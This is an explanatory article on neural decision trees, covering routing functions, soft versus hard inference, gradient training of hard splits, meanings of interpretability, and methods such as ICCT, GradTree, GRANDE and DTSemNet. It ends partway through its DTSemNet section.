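# Neural decision trees: routing functions, axis-aligned and oblique splits, and what they do for interpretability

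## What a neural decision tree is

A neural decision tree is a machine-learning model that combines a decision tree with a neural network. It is structured as a tree, a branching sequence of tests that leads each input to a prediction. The network may provide the features being tested, the tests themselves or the final predictions, and its training method usually sets all the model's parameters together. People can follow a small decision tree step by step, but neural networks are often more accurate. Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for a model that is both easy to follow and accurate.

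Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives a toy example of a decision tree that a bank uses to assess credit applications. The first test, at the root, is whether the applicant already has a loan from the bank. If so, the tree rejects the application. The second test rejects the remaining applicants whose account balance is below 10,354.5. The third approves those over 26.5 years old and rejects the rest. The points that hold tests are internal nodes, and the end points are leaves. The three tests divide the space of possible applicants into four boxes, each with one constant answer. No applicant faces more than three tests, and the tests on an applicant's path fully explain the decision.

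Standard tree-growing algorithms such as CART (classification and regression trees) are greedy. At each node they try the available splits, keep the one that best separates the classes, and never revisit the choice. Marton illustrates the drawback with a dataset of heart-attack patients. CART splits first on a score for the motion of the heart wall, which is the best single split. A considerably more accurate tree splits first on pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) and then applies a different wall-motion threshold to each group. CART misses that tree because splitting on pericardial effusion is worse when judged alone.

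A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, applies a nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training uses gradient descent to reduce a loss J, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Each step updates every weight θ by the rule θ ← θ − η·∂J/∂θ, where ∂J/∂θ is the slope of J with respect to that weight and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many times and adjusts all the weights together, so early choices don't bind later ones the way they do in CART. However, the trained network is hard to interpret. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, point out that the effect of any one hidden unit depends on all the other units in its layer, so studying one unit in isolation reveals very little.

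### Learners, routers and leaves

In a survey of three decades of work on combining neural networks with decision trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) describe neural decision trees with three kinds of component. Learners on the tree's edges transform data as it passes from parent to child. Routers at the internal nodes determine which branch an input takes. Predictors, which the survey calls solvers, give the answer at the leaves. This scheme closely follows *Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019), which puts small networks in all three places. Learners are optional, and most designs pass the data along unchanged, but every tree needs routers, and designers disagree mostly about how those should work.

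A router can take three forms:

- x_j > b, a test on a single feature j against a threshold b. This is an axis-aligned split, because it cuts the input space parallel to the axes. "Income above 30,000" is an example.
- w·x > b, a test on the weighted sum w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n. This is an oblique split, and its cut can run at any angle. "Income minus 0.4 times debt above 20,000" is an example. An oblique split is sparse when most of its weights are exactly zero.
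- r(x) > ½, where r is a small neural network with an output between 0 and 1. The cut can then be a curve of almost any shape.

Each form is a special case of the next. An axis-aligned split is an oblique split with a single nonzero weight, and an oblique split is a network with a single unit. One of Tanno and colleagues' trees for handwritten digits uses a router with a layer of 40 image filters, an averaging step and two further layers of units, so even one routing decision requires more computation than anyone would do by hand.

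In these formulas, x may be the raw input, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel, or a list of learned features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from the raw input. That network is called the tree's backbone. The test w·x > b has the same form in both cases, but a person who knows what income means may have no idea what the backbone's 37th output means.

Neural decision trees also differ in their leaves. A fixed leaf gives every input that reaches it the same class, or the same distribution over classes. An expert leaf holds a small model, so two inputs that reach it can get different predictions. Li and colleagues call fixed leaves "bigots", a term from Frosst and Hinton, who joked that such a leaf is an expert who "does not look at the data after training".

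The choice of leaf affects how a reader can interpret the routers above it. If a fixed leaf always predicts "cat", the routers leading to it have to separate cats from other things, and a reader can describe them that way. With expert leaves, a router can send cats in both directions without hurting accuracy, as long as both experts recognise cats. Li and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using trees with the same architecture and the same starting weights apart from the leaves. The tree with expert leaves was much more accurate than the trees with fixed leaves, which Li and colleagues attributed to fixed leaves constraining the routers. But when a search procedure chose the architecture of a tree with expert leaves, the tree often shrank to a single branch, which is an ordinary classifier, and this was the most accurate model. At least on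 that dataset, expert leaves were accurate partly because they made the routing unnecessary.

### Soft trees and three ways to get a prediction

The trees so far are hard trees: each input goes down exactly one path. A soft tree sends every input down every path with some probability. Its routers output a number between 0 and 1 in place of a yes or no, usually through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In the version of Frosst and Hinton the probability of going right at node i is

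p_i(x) = σ(β(w_i·x + b_i))

where β controls the steepness. (The constant b_i here plays the part of a threshold with its sign reversed.) An input whose sum lies 0.2 above the boundary goes right with probability 0.55 when β is 1 and with probability 0.98 when β is 20. As β grows the soft test approaches a hard one.

The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the routing probabilities on the way to it, and the prediction of the whole tree is the average of the leaves, weighted by those products:

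P_ℓ(x) = product over the nodes i on the path to leaf ℓ of p_i(x) if the path turns right, or 1 − p_i(x) if it turns left

output(x) = P_1(x)·Q_1 + P_2(x)·Q_2 + … + P_L(x)·Q_L

Here L is the number of leaves and Q_ℓ is the prediction of leaf ℓ. If the leaves are experts, Q_ℓ also depends on x.

Suppose a tree with two levels of tests decides on a loan. The root sends one applicant right with probability 0.6. Its left child sends the applicant right with probability 0.1, and its right child does so with probability 0.55. The four leaves, from left to right, have fixed approval probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9.

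| Path | Path probability | Leaf's probability of approval | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.036 |
| left, right | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| right, left | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| right, right | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.297 |

Li and colleagues distinguish three rules for turning such a tree into a prediction. Soft inference takes the weighted average, which is 0.396 here, so the bank rejects the loan. The second rule uses only the leaf with the highest path probability. This is the leftmost leaf, at 0.36, so the bank again rejects the loan. Hard inference starts at the root and takes the likelier branch at every node. It goes right at the first node (0.6 to 0.4) and right again at the second (0.55 to 0.45), ending in the rightmost leaf, so the bank approves the loan.

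The same trained routers and leaves can therefore give opposite answers, depending on the inference method. Judged against the average, hard inference is wrong here because it takes the right-hand branch on a 60% probability and cannot go back, even though that side of the tree is almost evenly divided. The conflict disappears when the routers are confident. If one leaf holds more than half of the total path probability, it is the most likely leaf, and hard inference must also reach it because every branch on its path has a probability above one half. A leaf passes that threshold in a two-level tree if both branches on its path have probabilities of about 0.71 or higher, and in an eight-level tree if all eight are at about 0.92 or higher.

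The three rules also differ in how much computation they need and how much an explanation must include. Averaging uses every router in the tree, while hard inference uses only the routers on one path. The likeliest-leaf rule can require most of the tree to find the leaf, but its explanation lists only the tests on the path to that leaf. Frosst and Hinton chose this rule. Averaging gave them marginally better accuracy, but explaining a single prediction then required the filters at all the nodes.

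### Why a hard test gives no useful gradient

Soft trees exist mainly because hard ones are difficult to train with gradient descent. In the bank's tree, an applicant with 12,000 in the account passes the balance test whether the threshold is 10,354.5 or 10,400, so the prediction and the loss stay the same. The slope of the loss is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the threshold where it is, even if 13,000 would be much better. At the exact point where the threshold crosses the applicant's balance, the output jumps and the slope is infinite. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) write in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* that the derivatives are zero almost everywhere, "so that gradients can never flow". Axis-aligned splits are also hard to train because each one uses a single feature chosen from a list, and gradient descent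 can't move from "balance" to "age" in small steps.

There are three remedies. The first is to soften the test with a sigmoid during training, and perhaps convert the finished soft tree into a hard one. The second is the straight-through estimator, which uses the hard decision for prediction and a smooth substitute only to compute the gradient. The third is to re-encode the hard tree as a neural network that always picks the same leaf and that ordinary gradient descent can train.

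Softening works because the sigmoid has a slope. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) derive the gradient for a tree with one test and two leaves. If the leaves predict A and B, the test leads to A with probability p, and the steepness is β, then the slope of the output with respect to the threshold is −β·p(1 − p)·(A − B). The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A router with p near 0 or 1 therefore almost stops learning, even if it is sending inputs the wrong way. Frosst and Hinton had this problem when some nodes got stuck sending nearly all inputs to one side. They added a penalty that pushes each node to use both branches equally, and halved its strength at each deeper level, where an even split makes less sense.

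The straight-through estimator of Bengio and colleagues uses a very crude substitute for the gradient of the hard test. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the test's output and uses it as the gradient with respect to the quantity being tested, as though there were no threshold. The result is the gradient of a slightly different function from the one that makes the predictions, and following it is not guaranteed to reduce the loss. However, the tree stays hard throughout training, so it doesn't need to be hardened at the end. *GradTree* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) uses this estimator to train axis-aligned trees. The best-known exact encoding is DTSemNet, which is for oblique trees. According to a theorem in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026), its largest output always belongs to the leaf that the hard tree would select.

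### What "interpretable" can mean

Papers on neural trees nearly always describe the trees as interpretable, and they mean at least three different things by it.

One sense of interpretability is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton (2016) defines it in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and distinguishes two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. These can differ greatly for trees. A full axis-aligned tree with 20 levels has over a million leaves, but each prediction needs only 20 comparisons. Lipton concludes that trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same definition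 and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

A second meaning is that a reader can say what each part does. Lipton calls this decomposability, and gives the example of a node that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. It requires meaningful inputs, which is a difficulty for any tree on learned features. The parts may be hard to interpret even when the inputs are plain. Li and colleagues trained a tree with fixed leaves whose nodes partly matched natural groups, with animals together on one side. When they trained the same design from a different random start, no internal node matched a recognisable category, and accuracy was lower. They also complain that most neural trees use small networks as routers, so a reader may learn what a node separates but not how.

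The third meaning is that a reader can follow a single path to the prediction. Soft inference rules this out by construction. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko acknowledged that in their own soft regression trees no single leaf is responsible for the prediction, and that some of the interpretability is lost.

A tree can have any of these properties without the others. In a soft tree that tests one named feature at each node, every part is readable, but there is still no single path. A hard tree with a deep network in each router does give a single path, though every router along it is a black box. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree for handwritten digits is a mixed case. It has eight levels, and each test puts a weight on all 784 pixels of the image, so one path involves 6,272 weights. That is too many to work through by hand, but a person can display each test's weights as a picture and often see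 what the test responds to. The averaged prediction involves all 255 tests. Whether this counts as interpretable depends on which of the three meanings the reader has in mind. Silva and colleagues would say no, because they give the weighted sum and the smooth transition as two separate reasons why soft trees of this type are hard to read, and they remove both.

### Origins

Some of the earliest work, in the early 1990s, kept the tree and the network separate. One method that Li and colleagues describe, the entropy net, copied a finished tree into a three-layer network, with one unit per test in the first layer, one per leaf in the second and one per class in the third, then trained the network further. Hybrids appeared at about the same time. Li and colleagues list one from 1991, by Stromberg and colleagues, with a small neural network at each internal node. By their account, the first tree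 with expert leaves was the hierarchical mixture of experts of Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, which became a journal article in 1994. Each expert is a linear model, and soft oblique routers blend the experts' outputs on the way up the tree. Soft boundaries let neighbouring data contribute to each region's estimates, which are unstable under hard splits because each region has little data. *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression* (Suárez and Lutsko, 1999) grew an ordinary CART tree, let each input belong partly to several nodes, and tuned all the splits together with a rule similar to the one used to train neural networks. Tanno and colleagues list those splits as axis-aligned, but Silva and colleagues list them as weighted sums. Frosst and Hinton brought the idea into the deep-learning period by training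 a soft tree to imitate a network. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, their tree reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when also trained on the network's predictions, while the network itself reached 99.21%.

### Three positions on the split

Designers still disagree about what a split should test. Silva et al. and Marton want each split in the finished tree to test one input feature, because a person can read such a test directly. *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024), which presents DTSemNet, favors weighted sums of features, which can follow a slanted boundary with far fewer nodes. Other designs, such as neural-backed decision trees, which replace the last layer of an image classifier with a tree, test learned features because a single pixel carries very little information about what is in a picture.

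## The case for testing one feature at a time

If a bank turns down an applicant because the account balance is below 10,354.5, the applicant can check the balance, and a loan officer can argue that the threshold is too high. Neither needs to understand the rest of the tree. Suppose instead that the test is whether the balance minus 0.4 times debt plus 90 times age exceeds 12,000. The applicant can still calculate this, but hardly anyone would have an opinion on whether 90 is the right weight for age, and nobody can judge it apart from the other weights.

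Two research groups have built their methods around this difference. Andrew Silva, Rohan Paleja and Matthew Gombolay work on reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Silva and colleagues argue that people in healthcare and aviation must be able to follow a procedure step by step and hold machines accountable. Paleja, Niu and colleagues extend the argument to self-driving cars in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), since insurers, passengers, developers and the police may want to know how a car reaches its decisions. They want the controller itself to be readable, because a separate explanation of a black box may be wrong, or right only in some situations.

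The other group, Marton and colleagues, works mainly on tabular data. They cite a textbook by Christoph Molnar for the claim that people cannot take in an explanation with more than three dimensions at once. That is a good argument against splits that add up twenty features, but only a weak one against splits that add up two. They partly grant this, writing that weighted sums are hardest to read when they include many features.

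Single-feature thresholds also keep the units of the data. A balance threshold is an amount of money, whereas a sum of money and years has no commonly used unit. Marton and colleagues rescale every numerical column to a bell curve before training, so a trained threshold might be 0.3 instead of 10,354.5. The rescaling preserves order, so each threshold converts back to a single value in the original column. A weighted sum of rescaled columns doesn't convert back as simply, because its straight boundary generally becomes a curve in the original units. Tests on categories are harder to read, because Marton and colleagues replace each category with the average outcome of the other rows in it. A test on "occupation" therefore separates occupations with high averages from those with low ones, and a reader has to look up which are which.

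The last argument for single-feature splits is that they suit tables whose columns mean different things. Marton trained a tree and a neural network on the same simulated credit data, where loan status is either 0 or 1. The tree split between the two values, while the network's boundary varied between 0 and 1, even though no applicant can have a value in that range. Real tables also tend to contain abrupt changes, such as a medical risk score that jumps at a certain blood pressure. Hard single-feature splits produce such jumps, while neural networks tend towards smooth functions. The argument applies only to tables, and Marton lists images and text among the method's unsolved problems.

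Gradient descent can't switch from one column to another in small steps, so it can't produce single-feature splits on its own. At least four techniques let it do so.

### Simplifying the tree after training

Silva and colleagues train a soft oblique tree and make it axis-aligned at the end. Each node passes w·x − b through a sigmoid, where b is the threshold. Once gradient descent has set the weights and thresholds, the conversion has four steps:

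1. At each node, keep the largest weight w_j and set the others to zero.
2. Divide b by w_j, so that the test becomes x_j > b/w_j and compares the raw feature with a number in its own units.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a hard yes or no.
4. At each leaf, keep only the action with the highest value.

Suppose a trained node tests whether 0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2 exceeds 3. The conversion drops x_2 and leaves x_1 > 5. An input with both features equal to 4 has a sum of 4.4 and passes the original test, but fails the new one. Dropping x_2 amounts to assuming it is always zero. If x_2 is usually about 4, a threshold of 1.67 on x_1 would be much closer to the original test.

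The choice of feature also depends on how the columns are scaled. Measuring income in thousands multiplies its weight by 1,000 without changing what the node does, so weights are comparable only if the features have similar ranges. Silva and colleagues write the rule as picking the largest weight, which would choose a weight of 0.5 over one of −5. Paleja and colleagues describe the same procedure as picking the largest magnitude, which is more sensible, and note that a negative weight reverses the inequality.

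Silva and colleagues apply the same conversion to rule lists, which are trees where a "yes" always leads straight to a leaf. A rule list reads as "if A, do this; otherwise, if B, do that", with no branching to keep track of.

Silva and colleagues also found that the choice of learning algorithm matters even for a single threshold. Their example is an agent that moves left or right along four positions, with rewards at positions 2 and 3. The best policy is to go right below 2.5 and left above it. Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, has five thresholds at which the updates cancel out and learning can stall, and only one of them is 2.5. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of the actions directly, have only one such threshold, at about 2.465. The team therefore uses policy gradients.

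The main weakness of this approach is that the tree is converted after training, so the user gets a different tree from the one that was optimised. Paleja and colleagues found that the converted tree often performs far worse.

### Binning every feature

*Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales, 2018) divides each feature into bins separately and makes a leaf for every combination of bins, without forming a weighted sum of features.

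To sort a feature x into n + 1 bins, the model learns n cut points c_1 < c_2 < … < c_n and computes a score for each bin:

o_k = k·x − (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_(k−1))

It then divides the scores by a temperature τ and applies softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total so that the results add to 1. The scores of neighbouring bins differ by o_(k+1) − o_k = x − c_k. A bin therefore scores higher than the one below it exactly when x is above the cut point between them, so the bin containing x always has the highest score.

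Yang and colleagues use cut points of 0.33 and 0.66 as an example. The three scores are x, 2x − 0.33 and 3x − 0.99. For x = 0.5, they are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.51. With τ = 1, the bin probabilities are 0.31, 0.37 and 0.32. With τ = 0.1, they are 0.13, 0.72 and 0.15, and with τ = 0.01, the middle bin has nearly all the probability. The cut points have useful gradients as long as τ isn't too small, and lowering τ during training makes the tree nearly hard by the end.

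To combine the features, the model multiplies every bin probability of one feature by every bin probability of the next (a Kronecker product). If one feature has bin probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and another has 0.8 and 0.2, the four leaves get 0.08, 0.02, 0.72 and 0.18. With D features and n cut points each, there are (n + 1)^D leaves:

| Features | Leaves with one cut point per feature | Leaves with two cut points per feature |
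|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 531,441 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion |

Yang and colleagues call this growth a key drawback. For datasets with more than 12 features, they train ten trees on ten random features each and combine their predictions by vote, which they admit makes the model harder to interpret. Many leaves stay empty, and the model can discard a feature by moving its cut points outside the range of the data. On one dataset with three features, all ten training runs discarded the same two. But empty leaves and discarded features help only after training, because the model has to compute every leaf during training.

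The grid of bins is also rigid, because each cut point applies everywhere. The more accurate tree for heart-attack patients used different wall-motion thresholds for patients with and without fluid around the heart. The grid needs two cut points for wall motion to represent this, and because it splits both groups at both thresholds, it needs six leaves where the tree needs four.

### Choosing the feature during training

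Paleja, Silva, Gombolay and their colleagues move the conversion into training. Each node in their interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) stores a weight for every feature but uses only one of those weights when the tree makes a decision.

In the paper's worked example, a node has weights w = (2, 1), a threshold b = 1 and a steepness of 1, and the input is x = (2, 3). The node first applies softmax to the absolute values of the weights, giving 0.73 and 0.27. It replaces the larger value with 1 and the smaller with 0, then multiplies the result by the original weights, leaving (2, 0). The weighted sum minus the threshold is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the sigmoid of 3 is 0.95. The node rounds this probability to 1 and sends the input left. A reader sees only the simplified test, x_1 > 0.5.

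The ICCT trains through both replacements with the straight-through estimator. For the choice of feature, the gradient comes from the softmax, which depends on both weights, so the unused weight of 1 gets a gradient too. That weight can grow until it overtakes the other, and the node then tests x_2. Paleja and colleagues could have made the softmax nearly hard by lowering its temperature, but this can make the gradients erratic and training unstable, so they left the temperature at 1.

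The tree is thus hard and axis-aligned from the start, so the user reads the same tree that training optimised. Switching features can still be abrupt, because each node has a single b shared by all features. If the second weight in the example rises to 2.1, the test jumps from x_1 > 0.5 to x_2 > 0.48, even if 0.48 is a poor threshold for x_2.

### GradTree's separate thresholds

GradTree, Marton and colleagues' method, avoids this problem by storing a threshold for every feature at every node. It also stores a choice score for every feature, so it can choose a feature separately from setting its threshold. An ordinary tree of depth d has 2^d − 1 internal nodes, each with one feature and one threshold. For n features, GradTree needs n scores and n thresholds at each of these nodes. Marton and colleagues call this a dense representation.

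At each node, GradTree passes the choice scores through entmax, a relative of softmax that can set low scores to exactly zero. It then replaces the highest result with 1 and the rest with 0, giving a list c. If t is the node's list of thresholds, the test is

s(x) = round(σ(c·x − c·t))

Only the chosen feature j survives the multiplication by c, so s(x) is 1 if x_j is above its threshold and 0 if it is below. In GradTree a 1 leads left. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts in the opposite order, which merely swaps the branches.) The routing formula for a leaf ℓ is

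reach_ℓ(x) = product over levels k = 1 to d of [(1 − r_k)·s_k(x) + r_k·(1 − s_k(x))]

where s_k is the test at level k on the way to the leaf, and r_k is 0 if the path turns left there and 1 if it turns right. The product is 1 for the leaf that the input reaches and 0 for all the others. The tree adds up reach_ℓ(x)·Q_ℓ over all leaves, where Q_ℓ holds the leaf's class scores, and turns the result into probabilities with softmax.

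An example tree has depth 2 and three features: existing loan (0 or 1), balance in thousands, and age. An applicant aged 24 has no loan and a balance of 12.

| Node | Choice scores after entmax (loan, balance, age) | Feature tested | Threshold | Value minus threshold | Sigmoid | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | loan | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Left child | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | age | 40 | −16 | 0.00 | 0 |
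| Right child | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | balance | 10.4 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 1 |

The four leaves, from left to right, then get

- left, left: 0 × 0 = 0
- left, right: 0 × (1 − 0) = 0
- right, left: (1 − 0) × 1 = 1
- right, right: (1 − 0) × (1 − 1) = 0

The applicant lands in the third leaf, which approves the loan. The formula computes the left child even though it has no effect on the result. Doing so lets a computer process a whole batch of applicants as one set of matrix operations.

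Now suppose the correct answer was to reject. The backward pass skips the rounding and uses the slope of the sigmoid, which at the right child is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14. Gradient descent raises the balance threshold a little and also changes the choice scores. If the node's stored threshold for age is 26.5, the applicant is below it, and a test on age would have sent the applicant the other way. The score for age therefore rises and the score for balance falls. After enough such examples, the node switches from "balance above 10.4" to "age above 26.5". Until then the age threshold doesn't change, because a threshold gets no gradient while the node isn't testing its feature.

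The left child shows why the columns need rescaling. A gap of 16 years falls on the flat part of the sigmoid, where the gradient is almost zero, and a gap of 1,600 in currency units would make the gradient even smaller.

Marton and colleagues compared GradTree, which chooses features deterministically, with two variants. They measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. On two-class datasets, GradTree averaged 0.77, only slightly above the 0.76 of a variant that hardened the choice gradually, but well above the 0.57 of one that drew the choices at random during training.

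After training, a program can discard the unused scores and thresholds and prune the branches that no training example reaches, which leaves an ordinary decision tree.

Marton acknowledges three limits of this method. The gradient of the choice scores shows at best whether the current feature is good, not which feature would be the best replacement, so finding a good feature often takes trial and error. Training can also be unstable, because a new test at the root sends different inputs to every node below and may make their thresholds useless. Since the method trains full trees, each extra level doubles the number of nodes, which limits the depth to about 10.

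### GRANDE and the cost of many trees

*GRANDE* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) extends GradTree to an ensemble, a set of trees that predict together. It gives each leaf its own weight, instead of one weight per tree, so a tree can count for a lot on some inputs and very little on others. For each input, the model takes the weight of the leaf that the input reaches in each tree, applies softmax to those weights, and uses the results to compute a weighted average of the trees' predictions.

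Suppose a model has three trees and an input reaches leaves with weights of 3, 0 and −1. Softmax turns these into shares of 94%, 5% and 2% (rounded), so the first tree practically determines the prediction. Another input might reach leaves with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which give shares of 37%, 33% and 30%, so no single tree explains the prediction.

GRANDE also replaces the sigmoid in the backward pass with a scaled softsign function, ½(z/(1 + |z|) + 1), whose slope falls much more slowly. When a value is 10 units from the threshold, the softsign's slope is about 90 times the sigmoid's, so distant examples still influence the split. Marton found no significant benefit in single trees and suggests that the larger changes to thresholds destabilise those trees. In an ensemble, these changes do less harm and make the trees more varied.

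The drawback is that a reader now has many trees to interpret. Leaf weights can help, as Marton and colleagues illustrate with a model of 1,024 trees that detects phishing websites. For one site, a single tree of depth 2 accounted for 94% of the prediction. It classified the site as phishing because the domain name had an added prefix or suffix, which in this dataset always indicates phishing. Anchors, a separate method that searches for conditions sufficient to fix a model's prediction, produced the same rule. Because the main tree's share is 94%, the other 1,023 trees can't overturn the decision as long as the main tree gives phishing a probability above about 53%.

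However, Marton and colleagues picked this site because it fits a simple rule, and they point out that other sites are harder to classify. Even here, the 94% depends on the leaf weights in all 1,024 trees, so a person can read the main tree but needs a computer to identify it. They present GRANDE as trading interpretability for performance, which seems right because, although each test is as readable as before, there are far too many for anyone to read the whole model.

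### The objection that the trees get too deep

Critics object that some boundaries depend on several features at once. If a bank should lend whenever income exceeds debt, one oblique split is enough. An axis-aligned tree has to approximate the slanted line with a staircase of horizontal and vertical cuts, and a closer approximation needs more steps. Each test is easy to read, but the reader has to combine many of them to see that the rule is "income exceeds debt". Marton accepts that axis-aligned trees may need to be deeper or to work in ensembles, and Paleja and colleagues accept that very deep trees are hard to understand.

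Marton replies, in part, that such boundaries are less common in tables than the objection implies. Features often have direct, separate relationships with the outcome, and where the outcome changes abruptly at a threshold, an axis-aligned split fits the change exactly. Limiting each test to one feature also makes it harder for a tree of a given depth to fit noise. How well this answers the objection depends on the dataset, and it doesn't help the bank that cares about the difference between income and debt.

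Paleja and colleagues reply by changing the leaves. An ICCT has to output continuous quantities such as a steering angle, and a tree with fixed leaves can only approximate these in steps. Their expert leaves compute a weighted sum of a few features, which each leaf selects the same way a node selects its one feature. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, trees reached the maximum score with eight leaves when each leaf used one feature, four leaves with two features, and two leaves with three. A tree with fixed leaves fell slightly short even with 32. The pattern was less regular across all six tasks. Paleja and colleagues concede something to the critics here, since expert leaves bring weighted sums back into the model. But the sums are short, and a reader following one path meets them only at the end, after a series of single-feature tests.

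## The case for testing weighted sums of features

Designers who favour oblique splits generalise from cases like a bank that lends whenever income exceeds debt. One weighted sum can replace many single-feature tests, so the tree stays small enough for a person to understand as a whole.

Miguel Carreira-Perpiñán and his colleagues at the University of California, Merced, favor testing weighted sums of features. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022) accept that axis-aligned trees are among the most interpretable models, but only when they are fairly small. A person can hardly interpret a tree with thousands of nodes, and the researchers think axis-aligned trees usually grow too large or predict too poorly when the data have many correlated features.

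*Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, which introduced DTSemNet, gives an example from reinforcement learning in which a tree lands a simulated spacecraft, using eight measurements to choose among four actions. The DTSemNet tree, which is oblique, has 32 leaves. VIPER, a method that trains a CART tree to imitate a neural network, needed more than 1,300 leaves for comparable performance. Counting leaves somewhat favours the oblique tree, because each of its 31 tests has eight weights and a threshold. Even so, those tests contain only 279 numbers in total, while a tree with 1,300 leaves has 1,299 thresholds and a feature to look up for each.

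### Staircases and corners

An axis-aligned tree needs extra leaves when the boundary between classes is diagonal. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a square where x_1 and x_2 both run from 0 to 1, and the correct answer is "yes" whenever x_2 > x_1. One oblique test classifies every input correctly with two leaves. An axis-aligned tree can only cut the square into rectangles, so it must approximate the diagonal. It can use tests on x_1 to cut the square into k vertical strips, each 1/k wide, and then apply one threshold on x_2 within each strip.

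Inside a strip, the true boundary rises by 1/k from the left edge to the right edge. The best threshold is halfway up, which leaves two small triangles on the wrong side. Each triangle is 1/(2k) wide and 1/(2k) high, so its area is 1/(8k²). The share of inputs that the whole tree gets wrong is

k strips × 2 triangles × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k)

Reducing the error to 1% therefore requires 25 strips. The tree needs 24 tests to separate the strips and 25 more for the thresholds, for a total of 49 tests and 50 leaves. Reducing the error to 0.1% requires 500 leaves.

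The axis-aligned tree needs more leaves as more features enter the rule. If the answer is "yes" when x_3 exceeds the average of x_1 and x_2, the strips become a k × k grid of square columns, and the error is 1/(6k). Reducing the error to 1% takes 17 × 17 = 289 columns and 578 leaves, while the oblique tree still has two leaves.

Murthy and colleagues described this "staircase-like structure" in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* (1994), and it remains the main geometric argument for oblique splits. How much it harms interpretability depends on what the reader wants to understand. If the tree finds the strip by repeated halving, no input goes through more than six of the 49 tests, so a single prediction is easy to follow even when the overall rule is hard to see.

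Axis-aligned splits can also fit the data better than oblique ones. *Geometric Decision Tree* (2010), which proposes a method for oblique trees, grants that axis-aligned trees work well when the true boundaries run parallel to the axes. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when x_1 > 0.5 and x_2 > 0.5. A tree with two single-feature tests and three leaves classifies every point correctly. A single oblique test can't, because it splits the square along a straight line and the true boundary has a corner. The best 45-degree split, x_1 + x_2 > 4/3, misclassifies one twelfth of the square.

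An oblique tree can also solve this problem with three leaves, since a single-feature test is a weighted sum with one nonzero weight. The best oblique tree for any problem is therefore never larger than the best axis-aligned one. But the extra weights bring no benefit here, and training has to set them to exactly zero. If training ends with x_1 + 0.03x_2 > 0.515, the boundary is almost right, but the reader has to wonder whether the 0.03 means anything.

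### Why oblique trees were rarely used

Oblique trees are never larger than axis-aligned ones, but for a long time the difficulty of training them limited their use. With 100 data points and five features, there are at most 500 single-feature splits, so CART can try them all. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) gives a formula for the number of ways an oblique split can divide the same points, which comes to about 79 million.

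Older methods search only a small part of the space of possible weighted-sum splits. *CART-ELC* (Laack, 2025) describes two of them. CART-LC (1984) starts with the best single-feature split and adjusts its coefficients as long as the split improves. OC1 (Murthy and colleagues) starts with a random split and makes random changes when its adjustments stop helping. Both often end with a split that is far from the best, even though no small adjustment improves it. According to *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, 2018), the results were so poor that an axis-aligned tree often had a lower test error than an oblique tree of similar size.

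Laack's own method returns to exhaustive search but considers only splits that pass through data points and use at most r features. This is practical only for small problems. Laack estimates that finding one split with r = 3 and 5,000 data points takes about 300 trillion operations, and in the experiments, r values of three or more usually required too much computation.

DTSemNet and Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali's tree alternating optimisation (TAO) avoid this search. They improve all the tests in a tree of fixed shape and keep the tree hard throughout training.

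### How DTSemNet turns a tree into a network

DTSemNet represents a hard oblique tree as a neural network that makes the same predictions. It relies on ReLU, a standard function in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). An input goes through three layers:

1. Each internal node i has one linear unit, which computes I_i = w_i·x + b_i. The tree goes right at the node if I_i is positive and left if it is negative.
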